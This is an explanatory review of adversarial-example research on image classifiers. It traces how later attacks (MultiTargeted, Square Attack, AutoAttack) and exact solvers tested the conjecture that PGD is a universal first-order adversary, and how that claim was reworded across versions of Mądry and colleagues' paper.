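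## How much later attacks and exact solvers improved on PGD

Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack two of their networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, but at first withheld the weights. When they released the weights in late 2017, the challenge became a public test of their conjecture. An attack that beats PGD reveals adversarial examples that PGD missed, though it doesn't reveal the highest loss in the box.

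### The MNIST challenge

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released the weights of the MNIST network, trained with ε = 0.3, in October 2017. After that, entrants could use the gradients, the weights or anything else, with no limit on computation. Each entrant submitted one altered version of each of the 10,000 test digits, and the organizers measured the network's accuracy on them. They stopped accepting entries in May 2022. The table shows some of the results, and its last column includes digits the network gets wrong without any attack.

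| Attack | Date | Accuracy | Digits misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | November 2017 | 92.52% | 748 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% | 1,038 |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% | 1,121 |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% | 1,164 |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% | 1,175 |
| PGD from output-diversified starts | February 2020 | 88.13% | 1,187 |
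| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% | 1,200 |

Going from one run to 50 broke 290 more digits, while nearly four years of new attacks added only 162. A single run missed 38% of the 1,200 digits that the best attack broke. Restarts therefore helped the attacker considerably on this network, even though the 2017 histograms showed tightly clustered losses.

The conjecture that no other first-order attack does much better holds up well if PGD is run with restarts. With 50 restarts, PGD found adversarial examples for 86.5% of the 1,200 digits. Progress after that was slow, and the eight best entries are between 88.00% and 88.42%, within 42 digits of one another.

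This agreement is better evidence than agreement among PGD restarts, although several of the eight attacks are closely related to PGD. The list also gives each attack a separate score. If the attacks fooled the network on different digits, an attacker who pooled them would reduce accuracy below 88.00%.

### The CIFAR-10 challenge

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the CIFAR-10 challenge in the same way, with ε = 8. One run of 20-step PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 47.04%, and ten restarts reduced it to 45.21%. By late August 2018, the best entry was the Distributionally Adversarial Attack, a variant of PGD that optimizes over distributions of images. It reduced accuracy to 44.71%. A year later, Gowal and colleagues took first place with 44.03%.

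PGD came closer to the best known result on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. A single run succeeded on 95% of the images that the best of these attacks broke, and ten restarts succeeded on 98%. These shares are slightly inflated because they count the many images that the network misclassifies without an attack, but excluding those would lower the shares by only a point or two. Restarts helped less than on MNIST, which fits the tighter clustering that Mądry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10.

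### PGD and a rival with equal computation

The challenge entries used very different amounts of computation, so an entry may have scored better only because it used more. Gowal and colleagues avoided this problem by giving ordinary PGD the same number of gradient steps as their MultiTargeted attack, which aims at each wrong class in turn. Each run took 1,000 steps. On MNIST, PGD had 1,800 restarts and MultiTargeted had 200 for each of the nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, PGD had 180 and MultiTargeted had 20 per wrong class.

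They also tuned PGD for each network, trying different surrogate losses, step sizes and optimizers and keeping the version that fooled the network most often. They found that Adam, an optimizer that adapts each pixel's step to its past gradients, was usually more consistent than the sign step. The tuned attack is therefore a stronger baseline than the PGD of 2017. The "combined" attack below alternates between the margin loss and the nine targeted losses and needs about 11% more computation.

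| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD with restarts | 89.62% (100 steps, 50 restarts) | 45.21% (20 steps, 10 restarts) |
| Tuned PGD, same steps and restarts | 89.03% | 45.18% |
| Tuned PGD, 1,000 steps | 88.21% (1,800 restarts) | 44.51% (180 restarts) |
| MultiTargeted, equal computation | 88.43% | 44.05% |
| Combined attack | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| Last three attacks pooled | 88.18% | 44.03% |

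In the MNIST column, tuning accounts for 59 of the 162 digits. Longer runs and more restarts, which took 360 times as many gradient steps, account for another 82. That leaves only 21 digits between ordinary PGD and the best entry in the challenge.

These results strongly support the conjecture on MNIST. MultiTargeted did slightly worse than PGD, and the other two attacks together broke only three digits that PGD had missed. But PGD needed up to 1.8 million gradient steps per digit, so stopping after a few restarts because the losses were clustered would have been much too early.

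On CIFAR-10, tuning PGD produced adversarial examples for only three more images, and 900 times as many gradient steps produced them for another 67. MultiTargeted, which changes the surrogate loss, then succeeded on 46 more, about 1% of the 4,451 images on which PGD had originally failed, with no extra computation. MultiTargeted uses only gradients, so the conjecture covers it, and it found adversarial examples that 180 tuned PGD restarts had missed.

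Whether that refutes the conjecture depends on what "significantly better" means. PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was off by half a percentage point, which hardly matters for most purposes. But PGD was wrong about each of those 46 images, and more restarts would probably not have corrected that.

The gap was a little larger on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. PGD left 53.70% accuracy and MultiTargeted left 53.07%. The published figure, from a 1,000-step attack, had been 56.53%, so most of the error in that figure came from how people had run PGD rather than from a limit of the method.

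PGD's shortfall can also differ between networks. Gowal and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. A network with extra "denoising" layers looked more robust than a standard one under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Even half a point of error can matter if it favours one design over another, because it can lead researchers to prefer a defence that offers no benefit.

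### An attack without gradients

Mądry and colleagues expected PGD training to give an even stronger guarantee against "zero order" attacks, in which the attacker has no gradients and can only evaluate the network on chosen inputs. Their evidence came from transferred attacks, which are computed on a different network, but an attacker who can query the target network has far more information about it.

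Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe an attack that relies entirely on such queries. It works as follows:

- The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each stripe up or down by ε at random.
- It then picks a square at a random position and moves all the pixels in it to their upper limits or all to their lower limits. In a colour image, it chooses the direction separately for each colour.
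- If the margin loss rises, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes it and tries another square.
- The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as some versions of PGD shrink their steps.

On the MNIST challenge, Square Attack reduced the model's accuracy to 88.25%. It broke 137 more digits than standard PGD with 50 restarts and 11 more than the MultiTargeted entry. This contradicts the expectation that working without gradients would seriously handicap an attack. It also counts against the conjecture if the comparison is with standard PGD, because a first-order attacker can ignore the gradients.

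Tuned PGD with 1,800 restarts, however, broke four more digits than Square Attack did. The gradients of this network are therefore not useless, and a large gap between Square Attack and a weaker version of PGD partly reflects how little effort went into PGD. Still, the two results suggest that an attacker with enough computation gains almost nothing from having gradients on this network.

Square Attack may do well on MNIST because it makes large jumps. PGD can't move pixels with zero gradient, and zero gradients were common in the 2017 paper's MNIST network. Square Attack can move such a pixel by up to 0.6 in one step, which may carry it over the first layer's threshold. Square Attack also stays at the corners of the box of allowed perturbations, apart from clipping to valid pixel values, whereas PGD starts at random points inside the box.

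There is no theoretical reason to expect random search to find higher loss maxima than PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, on a smooth function, a random search of this general kind approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be the global maximum. The square-shaped changes also don't fully meet the theorem's assumptions.

Croce and Hein (2018) had already beaten a strong gradient attack with another method that doesn't follow the gradient. Their attack, described in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, uses the fact that many networks are linear within small regions of the input, and optimizes directly over those regions. In 17 of 18 experiments, it found closer adversarial examples than Carlini and Wagner's attack, by up to 9%. Because the attack needs the network's weights, the conjecture doesn't cover it, but the results show that gradient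 attacks left room for improvement on other networks too.

### AutoAttack and more recent networks

Running many attacks with very many restarts takes too much computation for routine tests. AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, needs less. It runs Auto-PGD once on cross-entropy and then once against each of nine wrong classes. It adds nine runs of FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest adversarial example instead of the highest loss, and one run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps.

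AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.04%. The combined attack, which took up to 200,000 gradient steps per image, reached 44.03%, a difference of one image. Tuned PGD with 180 restarts left 47 more images correctly classified than AutoAttack did. On this network, using different attacks was therefore far more efficient than restarting the same one.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 networks from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 networks, the difference was more than ten percentage points. Some of those were defences with masked gradients, so we can infer little from them about PGD on ordinary adversarially trained networks. For Mądry and colleagues' network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy by three points from the 47.04% measured with a single PGD run.

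More recent results suggest that AutoAttack has usually been hard to improve on. RobustBench lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. For three CIFAR-10 networks published in 2023 and 2024, the two figures are identical, at 68.06%, 67.73% and 67.31%. For another, adding a MultiTargeted attack lowered accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56%, a difference of two images.

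A 2024 network that uses a method called MeanSparse is an exception. AutoAttack left it with 72.08% accuracy, but Auto-PGD reduced that to 68.94% when the attacker computed gradients through a smoother approximation of part of the network. This adapted the search to one unusual component, which a fixed set of attacks can't do. Where the two figures are identical for other networks, it is also possible that nobody has tried hard enough to find a better attack.

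### Why accuracy does not measure the gap in loss

The challenges and leaderboards measure accuracy, but the conjecture is about loss. An attack can raise the loss on an image without changing the accuracy, which changes only when the attack pushes the image across the boundary between classes.

Suppose that PGD's final margin losses on an image follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the network misclassifies the image when the margin is above zero. If the average is −0.03, about 7% of runs succeed, and 50 restarts have a 97% chance of at least one success. If the average is −0.10, even 100,000 restarts have about a 3% chance. The two histograms would be equally narrow, and nobody could tell them apart on the scale of the 2017 plots.

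Suppose another attack reaches a loss 0.15 higher on average. It would break the second image, which had survived 100,000 restarts, in nearly every run. But 0.15 is tiny compared with the range of losses across images, so one could still reasonably say that the attack had not found a significantly better maximum. Tightly clustered losses are therefore compatible with the 290 extra digits that restarts broke on MNIST, provided those digits lay close to the border.

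The accuracy gap doesn't show how close they were. Take the 46 CIFAR-10 images that separate tuned PGD from MultiTargeted. Here are three invented explanations, all of which produce the same two accuracies:

- PGD's best margins on the 4,451 surviving images are spread evenly between −5 and 0, and MultiTargeted raises every margin by about 0.05.
- The margins are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0, and MultiTargeted raises every margin by only about 0.005.
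- MultiTargeted finds an isolated peak on 46 images, 5 higher than anything PGD found, and gains nothing on the rest.

In the first two cases, PGD is close to the best first-order attack on every image, as the conjecture predicts. In the third, the conjecture fails completely on a small number of images. Distinguishing these cases would require the best loss of each attack on each image, but Gowal and colleagues report only accuracies.

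Another attack can also reach higher losses than PGD without lowering accuracy further. PGD had already fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 5,549 images, counting those the network misclassifies without an attack. Much higher losses on all of these images would leave the accuracy unchanged. So would higher losses on images so far from the decision boundary that even a large increase doesn't change the label.

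Average losses, such as those on which Auto-PGD beat fixed-step PGD, are more direct evidence, but they don't show how the improvement varies between images. An average over 1,000 images could rise because the loss increased slightly on every image or greatly on a few.

### Comparison with exact solvers

Each hidden unit in a ReLU network either passes on its input or outputs zero. Fixing every unit's state makes the network linear, so the best perturbation is easy to compute. Exact solvers search combinations of these states, discarding any that provably contain no adversarial example.

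*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to seek the nearest adversarial example, on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. After adversarial training, in the cases that the exact solver finished, the true nearest example was 0.193 away on average, and the one the attack found was 0.211 away. The researchers took this as support for the conjecture. However, taking random steps before the search helped little, while a small step toward the true optimum led the search to it, so the random starts had apparently missed its basin of attraction.

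*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used an exact solver to determine, for several networks, whether each MNIST test digit could be misclassified within the allowed perturbation. On an adversarially trained network with 400 hidden units and ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 9.03% of digits and the solver found them on 9.74%. On a 4,804-unit network trained to be provably robust, with ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% and the solver on 48.98%. PGD was more likely to miss digits whose nearest adversarial example lay near the edge of the box of allowed perturbations.

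In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) first ran AutoAttack and two kinds of targeted PGD with 500 restarts, then tried their solver-based attack on the digits that remained undecided. On a smaller variant of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, only 47 of 10,000 digits were undecided, and the solver-based attack broke 20 of them. On another MNIST network, it broke 32 of 616. Even where it failed, it generally reached higher margin losses than the gradient attacks.

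These gaps may not carry over to large networks. The number of combinations of unit states can double with every unit whose state the attacker can change. Tjeng and colleagues handled 107,496 units only because training had made most of their states constant across the box. Large networks trained only against PGD don't have mostly constant states, and their loss surfaces may be quite different.

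## How the universality claim was restated

Mądry and colleagues changed the wording of their claim between versions of the 2017 paper, so whether PGD's shortfalls contradict the paper depends partly on the version. Other researchers repeated the claim in both stronger and weaker forms.

### From "optimal" to "reliable"

In version 3 of the preprint, from 2017, Mądry and colleagues write that their training method uses "our optimal 'first-order adversary'". The 2018 conference text has the same phrase. Version 4 of the preprint, dated 4 September 2019, replaces it with "PGD as a reliable first-order adversary".

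A first-order attack is optimal if no other first-order attack beats it, and reliable if it gives about the same result every time. The restarts measured reliability on ten images.

The stronger claim nevertheless stayed in the paper. In the introduction to version 4, Mądry and colleagues still present PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning the strongest attack using local first-order information. An attack that fits this description is effectively optimal. They also kept the word "ultimate".

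The conference text is more cautious than version 4 in some places and less cautious in others:

| Passage | Conference text, 2018 | Preprint version 4, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract: whom the guarantee would protect against | "a well-defined class of adversaries" | "any adversary" |
| Introduction: PGD as used in training | "our optimal 'first-order adversary'" | "a reliable first-order adversary" |
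| Tests of other attacks | the hypothesis "is validated" | "more experimental evidence" |
| Title of the section on the method | "Towards Adversarially Robust Networks" | "Towards Universally Robust Networks" |

The narrower abstract also appears in Mądry and colleagues' final manuscript at MIT. The broader one is defensible if read closely, because its wording is only that the methods "specify" a guarantee, not that training against PGD achieves it. The guarantee also covers only images within a set limit on how much each pixel can change. By late 2017, researchers had fooled the MNIST network with images that exceeded this limit but looked hardly altered.

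"Validated" is too strong because most of the attacks in those tests were closely related to PGD. The wording in version 4 fits the evidence better.

The conference text also includes a remark, missing from version 4, about attackers without access to gradients. Mądry and colleagues point out that such an attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing each pixel slightly in turn and measuring how much the loss changes. For an MNIST digit, this takes 785 network evaluations per gradient, or 31,400 for a run of 40 steps. Access to the gradients therefore mainly saves the attacker computation. Square Attack, a later method, works without estimating gradients.

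Both texts contain the conjecture and the concession that isolated higher maxima may exist. Someone who reads only the introduction will therefore see a stronger claim than someone who reads the section on first-order adversaries.

In the slides for a 2017 talk, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues make an even stronger claim, suggesting that the maxima they found are close to the global ones because the values are so concentrated. On a later slide, they warn that they had verified their attacks only "from the 'first order' perspective" and that much better maxima could exist beyond the easy reach of first-order methods, in which case the ones they found would not be close to global. On another slide, they phrase universality as a question: "PGD = a universal 'first order' adversary?"

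Mądry's MIT lecture notes, revised in 2019 or later, contain the most restrained version of the claim. Mądry and colleagues report the clustered losses but add that much larger maxima may exist "that PGD is unable to find". They call PGD the canonical way to generate adversarial examples, not a universal attack, and urge researchers to test each defence against attackers who adapt to it.

### A conjecture repeated as a finding

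In 2018, Zheng and colleagues introduced the Distributionally Adversarial Attack, the PGD variant that later led the CIFAR-10 challenge for a year. Their abstract, reproduced on OpenTrain's *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* page, begins with a sentence stating that recent work "has shown" PGD to be a universal first-order adversary, and that classifiers trained against PGD withstand a wide range of first-order attacks.

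The second half of that sentence reports a test result, but the first half was only a conjecture. The new attack was a small piece of evidence against the conjecture, because it is a first-order attack and did slightly better than restarted PGD on both public challenges.

A 2020 NeurIPS paper makes a softer claim, that PGD "is believed to be the strongest" first-order attack. By then, Gowal and colleagues had outperformed a carefully tuned PGD on CIFAR-10 by changing the surrogate loss.

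Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, cite the 2017 paper for a more limited claim, that the choice of optimizer is "far less important" than the decision to use an iterative attack. This claim is easier to test than universality because it compares two kinds of change to an attack and doesn't depend on attacks that nobody has invented yet.

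Later results mostly support the restated claim. Moving from one step to many completely broke the network trained against FGSM, while Auto-PGD's better step rule lowered average accuracy only slightly. But changing the surrogate loss mattered much more than changing the step rule, so an evaluation can use an iterative attack with a good optimizer and still greatly overestimate robustness.

The difference between the two readings matters when someone proposes a new defence. If PGD were universal, testing the defence against PGD would cover every first-order attack. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the conference where the 2017 paper appeared and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially. These results counted against the idea that one attack could test all defences, but much less against adversarial training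 by Mądry and colleagues, which was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

### What replaced the single strongest attack

Mądry also co-wrote the 2019 guidelines *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with Carlini and colleagues. The guidelines recommend adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Standard PGD is a reasonable place to start, but surviving it is not enough, and the guidelines don't name any other attack as sufficient.

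Restarts and convergence checks have a supporting role in these guidelines. Carlini and colleagues recommend using random starting points for iterative attacks and plotting the success rate against the number of steps to check that it has levelled off. They also advise including attacks that don't use gradients and warn that running several nearly identical attacks adds little.

Researchers have to vary both the number of restarts and the number of steps, because results can level off as one increases and still change with the other. This happened on the networks of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Shafahi and colleagues.

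Adding steps or restarts to PGD isn't enough against some defences. In 2020, researchers broke 13 published defences whose creators had already tried their own adaptive attacks. The researchers concluded that no single strategy would have worked on all 13, and that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

One of the 13 was the defence by Xiao and colleagues, on which Square Attack had done better than Auto-PGD. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the loss jumps and the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss even a short distance away. Restarting PGD from another point doesn't help, because the gradient there is also unreliable. The group instead estimated the overall slope from the loss at many random points close to the current image, and reduced the network's accuracy to below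 1%. For other defences, they had to change the surrogate loss or target a particular component.

Designing a new attack for every network on a large leaderboard is impractical. RobustBench therefore starts with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that makes the networks comparable. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks that lower a network's accuracy further, which corrects some of AutoAttack's overestimates of robustness.

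AutoAttack relies very little on restarts because most of its variety comes from using different attacks and target classes. Auto-PGD's rule for halving the step size replaces some of the manual tuning recommended in the 2019 guidelines, but each run ends after a fixed number of steps, even if the loss is still rising.

Croce and colleagues rank defences with an automated test, AutoAttack, which may seem odd if adaptive attacks can't be automated. They deal with this by excluding networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks whose output is random and networks that solve an optimization problem for every prediction. This removes many, but not all, of the defences on which AutoAttack would be misleading. The MeanSparse network was eligible, and an attack adapted to it still lowered its accuracy by three points.

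None of these standards treats similar losses across restarts as evidence that an attack has reached the maximum loss. Under them, evaluators use restarts to make an attack stronger and check the result by trying a different attack.

### The case for a modest version

There is still a good case that PGD is useful for training and as a first test. For training, Mądry and colleagues rely on Danskin's theorem, which describes how the worst-case loss changes as the weights θ change. If δ* is the perturbation with the highest loss, then under the theorem's conditions

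∇θ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The left side is the gradient needed to reduce the worst-case loss, and the right side is an ordinary training gradient computed on the attacked image. One can therefore find the worst perturbation and then adjust the weights as if it were fixed.

The theorem requires an exact maximizer and a loss whose gradient changes continuously. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly, since PGD finds only approximate maximizers and ReLU units make the gradient jump at some points. If the loss has peaks of 1.0 and 1.2 in the box and PGD finds only the lower one, the update reduces the loss there but may leave the worst-case loss at 1.2.

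Training can tolerate some of these misses because it attacks each image many times. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD within a batch, since every image gets a new random start each time it comes up again. Restarts would also slow training considerably. Training with k steps of PGD takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training, or about 41 times as long for their MNIST network. With 20 restarts per image, it would take about 801 times as long.

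After training, both the MNIST network and the wide CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images. But PGD generated those attacks too, so this accuracy can't show whether PGD missed any peaks.

Exact solvers provide evidence that doesn't depend on PGD. Mądry and colleagues cite tests by Carlini, Katz and colleagues in which adversarial training increased the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. Those tests used a very small network, but they show that training against PGD can produce real robustness even though PGD does not maximize the loss exactly.

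PGD needs restarts when it is used as a first test of robustness. According to a copy of the MNIST challenge page on Ecosyste.ms, an attack called AdvGAN, which trains a second neural network to generate the perturbations, reduced the challenge network's accuracy to 92.76% in September 2017, before the weights were public. After the release, one 100-step run of PGD reduced the accuracy to 92.52%, so even with full access to the weights, a single PGD run fooled the network on only 24 more digits than AdvGAN had. Increasing the number of PGD runs from one to 50 lowered the accuracy by far more than that.

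Measured by accuracy, the conjecture very nearly held for the two networks in the public challenges. But PGD missed far more adversarial examples on one of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues checked with an exact solver, so its record on the challenge networks does not reliably predict its error on a new defence.

It may not be reliable for other perturbation sets either. An ℓ1 limit, for example, caps the sum of the changes to all pixels. The steepest step under such a limit changes only one pixel, so PGD progresses slowly. A gradient attack that changes several pixels at each step has worked better.

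There is even less reason to rely on PGD outside image classification. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks has moved from small image perturbations to large language models, where the problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. An image attack has a numerical limit and a correct label, and pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text consists of separate words or word fragments, so a small gradient step usually doesn't produce another valid piece of text. Whether a model's answer counts as harmful can also be a matter of judgement, and then someone has to decide what to maximize, even with a perfect optimizer.
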